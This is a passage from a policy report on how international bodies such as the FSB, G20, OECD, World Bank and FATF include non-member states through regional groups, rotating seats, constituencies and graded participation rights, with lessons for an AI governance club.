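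The groups typically meet twice a year. When the Middle East and North Africa group met at Sharm el-Sheikh in January 2025, non-members got an update on the FSB's work programme and what it planned to deliver to the G20. Participants then discussed how to bring the region's perspective into planned initiatives, according to the Saudi Central Bank's *FSB RCG MENA Group Held its Meeting in Sharm Elsheikh* (2025). Groups can also do their own research. The Americas group has published at least three reports on shadow banking, meaning lending by firms that are not banks.

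No regional group can adopt anything. Only the Plenary, the meeting of all FSB members, can do that, and it works by consensus. The procedural guidelines of the FSB (2021) and the 2010 announcement together give the following cycle around each Plenary:

1. At least eight weekdays beforehand, the secretariat sends the papers to members. Non-member co-chairs who are attending get the same papers at the same time.
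2. The secretariat lists the papers it plans to share with the regional groups. Any member may object, and the Plenary then discusses the objection.
3. The Plenary meets. The member co-chair of a regional group introduces any paper that the group has written. Non-member co-chairs can contribute to the discussion, but the consensus is among members.
4. Within 14 days after the meeting, the secretariat shares the cleared papers with the regional groups.
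5. The groups discuss the FSB's plans at their own meetings and can propose issues for a later Plenary.

The fourth step matters most to an ordinary participant. A regulator in Peru, which does not currently hold a chair, may see a Plenary paper only after the Plenary has dealt with it. The regulator can still comment if the Plenary discussed an early draft that will come back to it, but if the Plenary adopted the text, Peru has only been informed. By contrast, the FATF, an anti-money-laundering body, aims to give its regional bodies documents at the same time as its own members.

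Relying on the member co-chair to introduce papers has another weakness, which is clearest in the former Soviet group. Russia is that group's only FSB member and has held the members' chair since 2011. According to the FSB's record of co-chairs, the Russian authorities have agreed not to take part in FSB meetings at present. The official who would normally introduce a paper from Armenia or Kazakhstan is therefore absent, for reasons unrelated to either country. The Armenian co-chair can still speak if present, but the group has lost one of its two routes to the Plenary.

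### Helleiner's criticisms

About two years after the first meetings, the political economist Helleiner (2013) identified four faults with the groups in *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013*. The FSB was not required to give feedback on the groups' recommendations, and the non-member co-chairs attended the Plenary only as observers. The groups also had no secretariats in their own regions, and it was unclear how the FSB chose whom to invite.

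The lack of a duty to reply is probably the most damaging of these. Suppose the Caribbean members of the Americas group send the Plenary a paper and hear nothing. They can't tell whether the Plenary rejected their argument for a good reason, put off considering it or never read it, so they don't know whether to improve the argument, wait or give up.

The FSB's position has some merit. Lombardi put its staff at about 20 in 2011, and six groups meeting twice a year could produce a lot of recommendations. Because the Plenary works by consensus, its members might also have to agree on why they refused a recommendation, and the true reason might be that one government objected and did not want others to know. But a reply can leave out who objected, and the FSB already answers public comments in writing.

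Helleiner wanted the FSB to make the non-member co-chairs full members of its Plenary, which would have let them block decisions. He also thought the FSB should eventually admit more countries, which would share seats to keep meetings manageable. The FSB has not adopted either proposal.

### What two reviews changed

In November 2014 the FSB (2014) asked the G20 to endorse the results of its own review of representation. The most visible change gave a second Plenary seat to Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, all of which were already members. This may have strengthened the voice of emerging economies, but it did not directly benefit non-members such as Kenya and Jamaica.

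Non-members also made two smaller gains. The FSB gave a standing invitation to the non-member co-chairs of the regional groups, who had previously been invited one meeting at a time. It also promised to make more use of its existing power to include non-members in committees and working groups, where officials write the texts that the Plenary later adopts. The co-chairs still had no part in the consensus after the review, and its published measures included neither a duty to reply nor regional secretariats.

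Early in 2020, the FSB (2020) completed a second review, this time of the regional groups themselves. Members and non-members from all six groups carried it out, led by Carolyn Wilkins of the Bank of Canada and Moses Pelaelo, governor of the Bank of Botswana. They found that both members and non-members valued the groups as a place to exchange views. This is weak evidence that the groups work, because people who regularly attend a meeting are likely to think it worthwhile, and they can value an exchange of views that changes nothing.

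The agreed actions were more specific than the finding. The FSB would involve non-members earlier, through working groups, surveys and workshops. It would make it easier for co-chairs to tell the Plenary about risks in their region and the effects of FSB policies there. It would also continue its yearly forum on emerging economies, which had not been held since 2017, and try out a conference open to all members of the regional groups.

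Some of this has continued. In November 2025 the FSB Plenary discussed risks specific to emerging economies (FSB, 2025). One Plenary each year gives particular weight to these countries' perspectives. In 2026 it was the November meeting, and the subject came up in several sessions, according to *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

In August 2026 the FSB (2026) appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, the governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank, as its Regional Engagement Chair for two years, to advise its chair and Plenary on how to use the regional groups. Al-Sayari sits in the Plenary by right and chaired the Middle East and North Africa group for its members from 2023 to 2025, and so may get more done than an invited guest. But Al-Sayari comes from a member state, and the job is to help the groups support the FSB's mandate, which is not quite the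 same as representing the groups to the FSB.

Progress on Helleiner's four points has been uneven. Co-chairs have a firmer invitation but are still not members. Neither the charter nor the 2021 guidelines require a reply to the groups, though a separate framework governs how the groups run their own meetings. The secretariat that supports them is still in Basel, and about 80 countries remain outside, with no public explanation.

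### Did the groups cause anything?

A consultation could follow all these steps and still change nothing. One way to check whether it made a difference is to look at two subjects on which poorer countries had strong reasons to speak up.

The first is correspondent banking. A bank in Barbados that wants to send or receive dollars usually keeps an account with a larger bank abroad, often in New York. If the larger bank closes the account because it considers the business too risky or too small, importers in Barbados struggle to pay suppliers and families find it harder to receive money from relatives. Many large banks closed such accounts during the 2010s.

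Concern about the decline in correspondent banking services persisted and was not confined to one region. The Americas group held round tables on it in Montréal in May 2016 (Schwartz 2016, *FSB's Americas Group Concerned about Decline in Correspondent Banking Services*). That group discussed it again in Santiago, and the Middle East and North Africa group discussed it in Abu Dhabi (FSB, *RCGs*).

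However, the FSB had already sent the G20 a four-point action plan on correspondent banking in November 2015, six months before the Montréal meeting, so that meeting cannot have started the work. Caribbean officials may have pressed the issue at earlier meetings, but their countries also belonged to the IMF and the World Bank and could complain there. On this evidence, the regional groups voiced a concern that others shared. They may have helped keep it on the agenda or supplied detail about which countries were losing accounts, but nothing in the public record shows that the FSB would have acted differently without them.

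The second subject is stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Central banks in emerging economies worry about these tokens. If people in Ghana move their savings from cedis into dollar tokens, the Bank of Ghana has less control over money and credit at home, and it may have no authority over the foreign company that issues the tokens. In July 2024 the FSB published a report on the cross-border problems that stablecoins raise for regulators in emerging economies.

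Here the timing is at least compatible with the regional groups having influenced the FSB. The FSB's *Other Meetings* records that the Americas group discussed stablecoins in Mexico City in the second half of 2019, and that the European group did so in Basel. But Facebook had announced its stablecoin, Libra, in June 2019, and finance ministries in rich countries were also alarmed. The list of meetings gives only topics, so it doesn't show whether anyone made a request. A governor in Mexico City may have asked for work on emerging economies, or the FSB's staff may have thought of it themselves nearly five years later.

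The FSB is probably more likely to listen to its regional groups on stablecoins than on most subjects, because an issuer can move to a country with weak rules and still sell to customers everywhere else. When it appointed Al-Sayari, the FSB acknowledged that it could make meaningful progress on stablecoins only if it understood what was happening outside its membership. This gives the regional groups a chance to influence the FSB, but it doesn't prove that they caused the 2024 report.

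The FSB's own procedure provides better evidence of influence. The working group that conducted the 2020 review included non-members, one of them as co-chair. Finextra's *FSB Americas group discusses stablecoins and cyber incidents* describes how the Americas group backed the working group's recommendations before the Plenary considered them. In April 2021, as a result of the review, the FSB changed its template for setting up new working groups. The template now requires officials to describe whether and how non-members from the regional groups may take part. Officials can still exclude non-members, and FSB members might have made the change without being asked, but there is at least a review, a recommendation and an altered template to point to.

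This kind of tracing is difficult at the FSB because its discussions are confidential and, under its guidelines, it does not publish summaries of Plenary meetings or the lists of agreed actions. Outsiders would not know if a co-chair from Zambia had persuaded the Plenary to rewrite a paragraph, or if the FSB had ignored every regional paper for a decade.

### Written comments compared with meetings

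Clubs can also publish a draft and let anyone comment in writing. The FSB does this alongside its regional meetings, on terms that are in some ways more generous. Commenters normally have 60 days, and the FSB publishes their responses unless they ask it not to. It publishes the final text with a report that summarises the comments and explains how it dealt with them.

That last rule comes close to a duty to reply, although the FSB may answer comments in groups. Oddly, a London bank that sends a letter about a draft can expect the FSB to explain publicly, at least in summary, what it did about the bank's point, while a central bank governor who makes the same point only in a regional meeting has no such assurance.

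The FSB consulted in writing on its own AI guidance. It published a draft of sound practices for financial firms adopting AI in June 2026, took comments and issued the final version, with twelve practices, on 15 October, according to 日本時事新聞. A regulator in Bangladesh, which has no place in a regional group, could respond to the draft. AI has also been on the agenda of the regional groups for Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa, but only invited countries and organisations could attend those meetings.

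Written consultation has its own bias, because a useful response to a technical draft takes staff time. Large banks and trade associations employ people to write such responses, while a small central bank may have one official covering the whole subject. An open invitation therefore probably draws more companies than governments of poor countries. Helleiner similarly worried that private financial firms often have better access to policymakers than other groups, and saw greater openness as a partial remedy. Publishing the responses helps, since anyone can then sort them by country and type of sender and see who is missing.

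Written comments usually come late. By the time a club publishes a draft, its officials have chosen the subject, ruled out some options and become attached to their wording. At a meeting held before drafting starts, participants can question whether the club has picked the right problem. Some concerns are also easier to raise in private. A central bank governor might tell fifteen colleagues that two local banks would fail under a proposed rule, but would be unwise to say so in a letter that the Financial Stability Board will post on its website.

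### Choices for whoever sets one up

An AI club that copied the FSB's regional groups could have trouble finding suitable chairs. The FSB has at least one member in each of its regions, so every group can have a member co-chair who knows the area. The G7 has no member in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, and only Japan in Asia. It could send a chair from another continent, who would know the G7's plans but perhaps not the region. Alternatively, it could let the non-members chair their own meeting. They would then control the agenda, but nobody within the G7 would be personally responsible for arguing their case. Under either option, the FSB's experience with Russia is a reason not to rely on a single state.

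The club also has to decide how early to share drafts. Early drafts leak, and a leaked banking rule can move markets. The FSB compromises by giving six non-member co-chairs the papers in advance and making everyone else wait. Most AI guidance is less sensitive, because a leaked draft principle on transparency, for example, won't move markets. There is a stronger case for delaying texts that describe how to attack a model or reveal planned export controls, and a club could hold those back while sending out the rest.

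Because the same people attend, organizers may be tempted to use a consultation to promote existing policies, which leaves less time to discuss new ones. The FSB planned to use dialogue with its regional groups in 2026 for a "particular push" on regional projects to improve cross-border payments. The projects may well be useful, and cheaper transfers would help many of these countries. But holding separate sessions for promotion and consultation, with a fixed share of time for drafts that can still change, would protect the time for discussing future policy.

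A duty to reply to recommendations is less demanding than any of this. For each recommendation, the club can state in a few lines what it changed or why it changed nothing, without revealing which member objected. Replies should be due before the text becomes final, because non-members can't act on a reply that arrives afterwards.

Several signs suggest that a consultation has turned into a briefing. Papers arrive after the meeting that adopted them, and the agenda is mostly updates, training and implementation reports. Non-members submit papers but get no answers. The organisers defend the arrangement by counting meetings or reporting that participants value it, but cannot name a sentence that changed because of it. Later, the non-members' governors or ministers who attended the first two meetings start sending junior officials to take notes.

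## Choosing who sits, for whom and for how long

A regional consultation can include every government in a region, but a seat in a club's own meetings goes to one state at a time. Somebody has to decide which state gets the seat, how long it serves and whether it speaks only for itself. When fifty or a hundred states want a handful of seats, most will not have one at any given time, so these decisions matter even more to them than to the states that do.

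### Ways to fill a seat

The simplest method is to let the host invite whichever countries it likes, as France did at Évian. The host can match the guests to the year's subject without anyone's approval, so it could add Brazil and Ethiopia to a summit on AI in farming within weeks. But guests who hope to return have a reason not to annoy the host, and hosts tend to invite friends. When Australia hosted the G20 in 2014, custom left it free to choose only about two of the guests. It picked New Zealand and Singapore, which The Conversation's *Who gets invited to the G20 summit, and why* called "safe choices".

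Under fixed rotation, states sit in alphabetical or another set order. A government knows years ahead when its turn will come, and it can't lose that turn by criticising a member. However, the order doesn't depend on a state's interest or ability. The seat may pass to a country in the middle of a civil war, or to one with only two officials working on AI, just as the club is rewriting its main text.

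States can also elect one of their neighbours to a seat. Ten of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council are chosen this way, for two-year terms without immediate re-election. The General Assembly formally elects them, but according to *Regional Group Democracy and Election to the United Nations Security Council* (Uzonyi, 2025), it usually just ratifies each regional group's choice. An elected state can claim a mandate from its region, unlike a state invited by the host.

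Using election records since 1948, Uzonyi found that richer and more populous states won more often, as did states that were more democratic than the average for their region. Uzonyi argues that the more democratic states do better because democracies are readier to settle disputes peacefully and find it harder to go back on a position. But being more democratic than the regional average helps only slightly in predicting winners. Adding it raised the accuracy of Uzonyi's model from 0.718 to 0.729, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Wealth matters because campaigning costs money, so in an AI club Nigeria would probably win more often than Malawi.

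Another option is to give the seat to whichever country holds a particular regional office. The G20, for example, has often invited the country that chairs ASEAN that year. The host then doesn't choose the country, and the country already has the job of speaking for its neighbours. But the region chose that country for other reasons, or because its turn had come. Under this method, Myanmar attended the G20 in 2014 for ASEAN, Mauritania for the African Union and Senegal for NEPAD, an African development programme. The Conversation pointed out that chairs that change so often may lack the knowledge and staff for the hundreds of meetings that precede a summit.

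Finally, several states can form a constituency with one seat-holder who speaks for all of them, so each state has some representation even while another country holds the seat. The seat-holder has to consult every government in the group and sometimes argue for a position that their own government dislikes. The group still has to choose the seat-holder, whether by rotation, by election or by deferring to its largest member.

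### How often a turn comes round

Suppose N states share S seats, serve terms of T years and take equal turns. S states sit in each term, so it takes N/S terms for every state to serve once. A state's turns therefore start N × T/S years apart. It sits for T of those years, which is S/N of the time.

| Case | States (N) | Seats (S) | Term (T) | Share of time seated | Years between the starts of turns |
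|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected seats on the Security Council | 188 | 10 | 2 years | 5.3% | 37.6 |
| Friends Group members outside the G7 | 58 | 6 | 2 years | 10.3% | 19.3 |
| The same, without EU states | 34 | 6 | 2 years | 17.6% | 11.3 |
| One seat for Africa | 54 | 1 | 2 years | 1.9% | 108 |

The Security Council figure is calculated for a single queue of the 188 states without permanent seats, but the Council divides its elected seats by region: three for Africa, two for Asia, two for Latin America and the Caribbean, two for the Western group and one for Eastern Europe. With equal turns inside each region, a Western state would sit every 26 years, a Latin American or Caribbean state every 33, an African state every 36, an Eastern European state every 44 and an Asian state every 53. Real turns are less equal, and the longest time without an election in Uzonyi's data is 74 years.

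A club that invites more supporters without adding seats makes the earlier ones wait longer for a turn. In May 2025 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group listed 55 states and the EU. Forty-eight of those states were outside the G7, and if they had shared six hypothetical seats, each would have had a turn every 16 years. By March 2026 there were 58 such states, which would add more than three years to each one's wait.

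Leaving the EU to speak for its own states would shorten the wait to about 11 years. Poland or Ireland might reasonably object that the EU's position is not always theirs.

Equal turns for states don't produce a fair balance between regions either. If the group still has only three African members, Africa would have a seat less than a third of the time. Reserving one of the six seats for Africa would solve this, and the three African members would each sit one term in three. Other African governments would also have a reason to join.

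In the last row, one seat rotates among all of Africa's UN members. A country that took it in 2027 would next hold it in 2135.

Suppose, more optimistically, that a Friends Group state gets its turn every 19 years and the G7 revises its code of conduct every five. The state would hold a seat during about one revision in ten, or one every 48 years on average. Rotation therefore gives a state very little unless the seat holder also speaks for the states that are waiting. At a minimum, the holder would have to send them the papers, collect their views before each meeting and tell them afterwards what it said.

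### How long a turn should last

Each state holds a seat for S/N of the time, whether terms last one year or ten. Shorter terms bring more frequent turns, but each new holder spends part of its turn learning who matters, which papers to read and when objections still count. The table below applies this to the six Friends Group seats, assuming that the learning takes six months.

| Term | Years between the starts of turns | Share of time seated | Share of time seated after learning the job |
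|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.7 | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| 2 years | 19.3 | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 years | 29.0 | 10.3% | 8.6% |

Extending terms from one year to two recovers much of the time lost to learning, while a third year adds little and makes everyone wait almost a decade longer for a seat. This favours two-year terms, but the result depends on the assumption that learning takes six months. If it takes a full year, a state with a one-year term leaves just as it becomes useful.

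Six months may be optimistic. The African Union gained a permanent seat at the G20 in September 2023. Five months later, in its *Decision on the Report on the Modalities of Participation and Priorities* (2024), the Union was still arranging a retreat to define the issues it would raise. It also asked South Africa's sherpa to pass on lessons from that country's long membership, and ordered a report on them for July, ten months after the Union gained its seat. Even in its third year as a member, the Union lacked a permanent staff for the work. Alfaro-Pelico (2026), in *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States’ G20 Presidency*, warned that until it had one, every new presidency would open with "the same scramble".

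A state with a rotating seat has a harder task, because most of the officials who learned the job will have retired before its next turn. Clubs can reduce this loss of expertise by replacing half the seat-holders each year, so that new holders serve with experienced ones. They can also let the next holder observe the last few months of its predecessor's term. Neither measure helps much unless somebody keeps the files between turns, which is a good reason to attach the seat to a regional organisation with permanent staff.

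### Sharing a chair at the World Bank and the IMF

The largest working example of constituencies is at the World Bank and the IMF. On the World Bank's resident board, 25 executive directors represent the member governments. Six of them represent only their own country: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, Britain and France. The rest represent groups of countries (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025, *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*).

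The six single-country chairs never rotate. A large country can also keep the chair of a mixed constituency, as Canada does in the group it shares with Ireland and much of the Caribbean. In other groups, including the two biggest African ones, the chair passes from country to country. Jamaica, in Canada's group, and Tanzania, in one of the African groups, are both represented on the board, but only Tanzania can expect to supply the director.

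Africa's three chairs on the World Bank's board represent very different numbers of countries. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank Shareholding Review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) reports that a director from Cabo Verde represents 23 countries, one from Tanzania 22, and one from Nigeria three (Angola, Nigeria and South Africa). Directors serve two-year terms, so if the countries in each group took equal turns, one in the largest group would supply the director every 46 years and South Africa every six.

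Until 2010 sub-Saharan Africa had two directors, each representing more than twenty countries. Governments agreed to add a third so that each could represent substantially fewer, but they didn't settle which countries would share the new seat. An even split of today's 48 countries would give each director 16. Instead, Vestergaard and Wade write, three countries "managed to grab the third chair for themselves", and the other two directors remained overloaded. They report that the IMF regards the episode as a case study in how not to add a chair.

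The main complaint is the workload. According to the Bretton Woods Project, each director's office has the same maximum number of staff, however many countries it serves. African directors must review dozens of complex documents by the same deadlines as colleagues who answer to one government. They must also reconcile more priorities, and negotiations within the group take unusually long because each government holds the chair so rarely. Half-hour calls to each government before an important decision would take a director eleven and a half hours for 23 governments, compared with an hour and a half for three.

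In their article, Hannah Ryder and Trevor Lwere of the consultancy Development Reimagined call for constituencies of ten or twelve countries, which would give 48 African countries four or five chairs. They are advocates, but the staffing problem they describe follows fairly directly from the number of countries each chair represents. More African chairs would require either a larger board or fewer chairs for others, and Vestergaard and Wade found European governments reluctant to give up their single-country seats. It would be easier to agree on more staff for larger constituencies, but that would not resolve disagreements among 23 governments sharing a chair.

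An AI club could make a spokesperson's job easier than it is at the World Bank, where a director must cast the whole group's votes as a block. In a body that discusses voluntary guidance, the spokesperson could report that nine governments support a paragraph, two object and one did not answer. The club would learn more from this than from a compromise that hides the objections, and no state would have to pretend to agree.

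### The African Union's move from guest to member

The G20's experience shows that which guests are invited depends heavily on who chooses them. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described the G20's early invitations to regional organisations as ad hoc and at the host's discretion. Britain invited ASEAN and NEPAD, Canada added the African Union, and South Korea brought in the Global Governance Group, a coalition of smaller states.

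Four of the five countries South Korea invited to the G20 summit in Seoul in November 2010 held office in a regional organisation or other group. *G20 Summit Cracks Open Door to Five Non-Members* (Deen, 2010) lists them as Malawi for the African Union, Ethiopia for NEPAD, Vietnam for ASEAN and Singapore for the Global Governance Group. The fifth guest, Spain, held no such office but has attended so many summits that people call it a permanent invitee. At Seoul the G20 announced a "broad consensus" that future summits would have at most five guest countries, at least two of them African.

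That left open which two African countries the host would invite. A few months later, the African Union insisted in its *Decision on the Outcome of G20 Summit* that the places belonged to the countries chairing the Union and NEPAD. Otherwise, a host could pick the two African countries least likely to disagree with it. By 2014, hosts customarily invited both chairs.

Until 2023 the African Union was only an "invited international organization" at the G20 (Wilson Center, 2024). At that year's New Delhi summit, the G20 made it a permanent member. *Symbolism to Transformation* (Matanda, 2025) describes this as the group's first change of membership since 1999. South Africa had been a member from the start, but Matanda notes that it had no mandate to speak for the continent and was wary of seeming to dominate it.

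The Union still had to decide who would sit in its chair. It chose the head of state who chairs it that year, assisted by the head of the African Union Commission, its permanent staff. ISS, an African think tank, saw in this a continued reluctance among governments to let the Commission represent Africa. If all 55 members took equal one-year turns in the chair, each would lead the delegation once in 55 years. (The Union has one more member than the 54 African states in the UN.)

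The African Union's choice of sherpa partly makes up for the yearly change of leader. Some had expected the job to go to a minister from Mauritania, which chaired the Union in 2024, but it went to Albert Muchanga, a Commission official. This means the people who negotiate the text can stay when the chair changes. Other delegates may still deal with a different country at each type of meeting, because the Union sends the chair of its council of ministers to foreign ministers' meetings and the chairs of its specialised committees to the finance and sectoral ones.

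Membership has improved the Union's access more visibly than its influence. After the 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro, Muchanga considered the Union's membership more than symbolic but said the Union had not reshaped the global economic agenda. Eickhoff (2025) likewise warned in *G20 Debt Negotiations* that a newcomer among experienced members might not affect decisions. In 2026 the Union used its seat in the G20's innovation group to argue that AI will help African clinics and farms only if they have reliable electricity, affordable connections and local data. It also asked for standards that smaller firms can meet. Alfaro-Pelico, who describes these efforts sympathetically, found that the Union had positions but lacked the technical staff to defend them line by line in several working groups at once.

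### South Africa and the 2026 guest list

In 2026 South Africa still depended on the host's goodwill to attend the G20, although it is a founding member and a permanent seat is supposed to remove that dependence. President Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and then announced that South Africa would not be invited to the next one, in Florida. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio extended the exclusion to the whole US presidency of the G20 (*America Welcomes a New G20*, 2025).

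Rubio's reasons included South Africa's relations with Iran and its treatment of white farmers. Experts have rejected the American allegations of race-based persecution as baseless, according to Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), an Associated Press report. Rubio also complained that South Africa, as chair, had ignored American objections to texts that were supposed to require consensus. A member could fairly want that complaint settled, but the G20 had no neutral body to settle it. It has neither a founding charter nor a permanent secretariat, as Sunny K S notes in *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (2026).

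South Africa answered that the host had no right to decide. The South African Presidency's *President Ramaphosa notes US statement on South Africa's G20 participation* (2025) said the country's membership rested with all the other members. Several of them agreed. France called South Africa a full member, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, urged Washington to invite it. But every other member still attended the first preparatory meetings in Washington in December 2025, as the attendance list in The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting* shows, and Poland came as a full guest. The African Union was there too, so it kept its seat when the host changed.

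The United States enforced the exclusion by not accrediting South Africa's delegation, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*, which also quotes South Africa's finance minister describing 2026 as "a holiday from the G20". By October, the South African ambassador in Washington had said the government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the 2027 host, as Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reported.

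South Africa can wait out the ban because its seat is permanent and the presidency moves on after a year. A state with a rotating seat could not rely on waiting, since a Friends Group country in the six-seat scheme that lost half of its two-year term to a hostile host would then wait more than 17 years for its next turn. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, regards the ban as a precedent for later hosts. The ban also weakens the "troika" of past, present and future hosts, which is meant to carry knowledge from one year to the next.

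The guest list for the Miami summit, due on 14 and 15 December 2026, has been just as hard to predict. The US treasury secretary had complained that the G20 had become "the G100" after 42 countries sent delegations to Johannesburg. Yet in early December Trump said that 14 or 15 additional countries would attend. Averre (2026), in *The Rules of Trump's G20 Depend on Who's Asking*, gives an incomplete list of them that includes Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Qatar, Singapore, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and some European states, but no African country.

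Ukraine asked to attend the G20 summit but was not invited, although Russia, as a member, was. Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) reported in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* that the heads of those three organizations were also left off the list. Inviting them was a longstanding practice, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *South Africa, Ukraine, UN* (2026), but no rule required it.

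The Seoul limit of five guests was not kept either. South Africa had 20 guest leaders at Johannesburg, several of whom chaired regional organisations. But the G20 Research Group (2025) lists Egypt and Ireland as having taken part in the sherpas' preparations, and does not list Jamaica, Kenya or Malaysia, which chaired the Caribbean, East African and Southeast Asian groupings.

The effect of a written rule about seats therefore depends on how it is carried out. An AI club could move responsibility for invitations from the host to a standing office, such as the OECD staff who already run the Hiroshima reporting framework. The office would send papers and meeting details to whichever state the region had named. The host would still control visas and entry to the building, so the rule should also let an excluded seat-holder join by video or name a neighbouring state to speak in its place.

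## Deciding what the seat allows its holder to do

If the G7 gave Kenya a two-year seat in its talks on AI, "seat" could mean very different things. A Kenyan official might receive each draft a month ahead, sit in the drafting group and be able to delay the final version. Or the official might only get five minutes to speak about a text the members had finished the week before.

Six rights make most of the difference, and a club can grant each of them separately:

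- Seeing drafts. With the papers in advance, an official can ask specialists at home what a clause would mean for local banks or hospitals.
- Speaking. The holder may have a right to the floor, or may have to hope that the chair finds time.
- Tabling text. The holder can put its own wording in front of the members, who then have to accept, amend or refuse it.
- Joining working groups. Officials write most of a text in these smaller meetings, well before ministers see it.
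- Voting, in clubs where a majority decides.
- Blocking, in clubs that work by consensus.

The list runs roughly from the weakest right to the strongest, but the weaker rights can matter more in practice. A government that first sees a paragraph on the day of the vote can do little except accept or reject it, while one that helped write it seldom needs to vote against it.

### The OECD's three grades of partner

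Few organisations have written these rights down as precisely as the OECD. Under rules that the council of the OECD (2022) adopted in July of that year, a committee can bring in a non-member as an invitee, a participant or an associate. The table compares the three. (A bureau is the small group that steers a committee's work.)

| Right or duty | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
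| Attending | One meeting at a time, sometimes only for certain items | All meetings, with a review every two years | All meetings |
| Confidential discussions | No | No | Yes, except on new members and a few other matters |
| Speaking | If the chair allows it | By right | By right |
| Proposing agenda items | No stated right | Yes | Yes |
| Serving on the bureau | No | No | Yes |
| Taking part in decisions | No | No | Yes |
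| Duty to follow the result | None | Only if it expressly agrees | Yes, unless it states otherwise |
| Fee | None | Yearly | Yearly, and normally higher |

An associate has nearly all the rights of a member inside that committee, and the council may let the committee call it a member. It can take part in a decision and then declare that the decision does not apply to it. This makes participation less risky for both sides, because a government that dislikes the result can opt out and has less reason to delay the others.

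Before admitting an Associate, though, the committee assesses the candidate's policies and requires it to have adhered to the legal instruments the committee names. This protects the committee against states that join to wreck its work, but it also gives power over the OECD's texts mainly to governments that already agree with them. A country that thinks the OECD's AI principles neglect its languages or its workers might have to adhere to them before it could argue for changes.

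OECD members keep tight control over admission. If a non-member applies on its own initiative, a single member can end the application by objecting within 15 days of being told about it. To bring a non-member into discussions of a legal instrument, such as the AI principles, even as an invitee, a committee must also notify the OECD's External Relations Committee. If any member raises the matter there, the council has to decide by mutual agreement.

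The council can also make a non-member an associate for one project or for the discussion of one instrument. The next time the OECD revises its AI principles, it could in theory give Kenya or Indonesia an associate's rights for that revision alone. But the resolution does not apply to the council itself, so the associate would help prepare a text that only members could adopt.

Two other features of the system would be easy for an AI club to copy. A committee that has kept inviting the same state for four years or more without proposing it as a participant must explain why, which makes it harder to keep a useful guest at the lowest level out of habit. The OECD also gives countries negotiating to join it access to committee work before they have any say in decisions. According to the OECD's *Participation Plan* for its public governance committee, they may join all discussions except confidential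 ones and see the related documents.

The OECD resolution's stated aims include raising the organisation's influence and the "global acceptance of its policy standards", as well as involving non-members in developing those standards. A non-member can still gain from an arrangement that a club designed for its own benefit, but a government offered the lowest grade might ask which of these aims its invitation serves.

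### The FATF's guest seats

The closest precedent for a rotating seat in an AI club comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. More than 200 belong to its wider network, most of them through nine regional bodies that assess their own members against the FATF's standards. The 38 include only one African country, South Africa, and no Caribbean countries.

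In June 2024 the FATF's president and the heads of the regional bodies agreed that those bodies needed a stronger voice. The next president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico, acted on this by creating a guest scheme. The FATF invites a country for one year, which covers three consecutive plenaries and the working groups that meet alongside them. The guest takes part in its own name, whereas it would normally attend as part of its regional body's delegation, if at all.

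Eight countries and territories have taken part. The grey list in the last column is the FATF's public list of places that have serious gaps in their controls and have promised to fix them. The FATF monitors these places closely.

| Guest | First plenary | Region | Grey list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | October 2024 | Caribbean | Not on it |
| Senegal | October 2024 | West Africa | Left it at that plenary |
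| Kenya | February 2025 | Eastern and southern Africa | On it throughout, and still there in late 2026 |
| Jamaica | October 2025 | Caribbean | Not on it |
| Nigeria | October 2025 | West Africa | Left it at that plenary |
| Barbados | October 2026 | Caribbean | Not on it |
| Namibia | October 2026 | Eastern and southern Africa | Left it four months earlier |
| Thailand | October 2026 | Asia-Pacific | Not on it |

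When it launched the scheme, the FATF (2024) said it wanted to hear from regions with few FATF members. Most of the guests come from such regions, but Thailand is an odd choice, because ten of the 38 members are in Asia and the Pacific. Central Africa has no member and has not yet had a guest. The Cayman Islands, a British territory with a huge financial industry, are hardly typical of the Caribbean.

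These oddities are possible because the FATF's president issues the invitations. The regional bodies have no published right to name the guest, so the scheme shares the main weakness of summit invitations, although it has already survived one change of president. With three guests a year and more than 160 non-members, each country would also wait over 50 years between invitations if all took equal turns.

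Guests may attend only the "open sessions" of the plenary and working groups. The FATF's announcements do not define this term, but it implies that members can also meet without the guests. The FATF has not announced any right for guests to table text, vote or block a decision. Of the four levels of say, guests therefore have a seat without a block. Access to the working groups is probably the most valuable part of the seat, because a Jamaican official can object to a sentence there while the text is still being drafted.

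It is hard to tell whether any guest has done so successfully, because the FATF does not appear to have published an evaluation of the scheme. In *FATF adds Barbados, Namibia and Thailand to its ‘Guest Initiative’*, O’Donoghue quotes the current president, Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom, as saying the scheme had "enriched the FATF's discussions". Thomson runs the scheme, so he would be expected to praise it.

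If guests have influenced the FATF's standards, the most likely example is the February 2025 revision, which encourages simpler customer checks where the risk of crime is low (FATF, 2025). About 1.4 billion people have no bank account, partly because banks demand documents that poor customers do not have. Senegal and the Cayman Islands were guests at both the meeting that released the draft and the one that adopted the final text, and Kenya was a guest at the second.

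But the work began with a review in 2021, three years before the scheme existed. Mexico had made the subject a priority of its presidency, and more than 140 banks, charities and others answered the public consultation. A guest may have improved the wording, but the FATF would very likely have made the change anyway.

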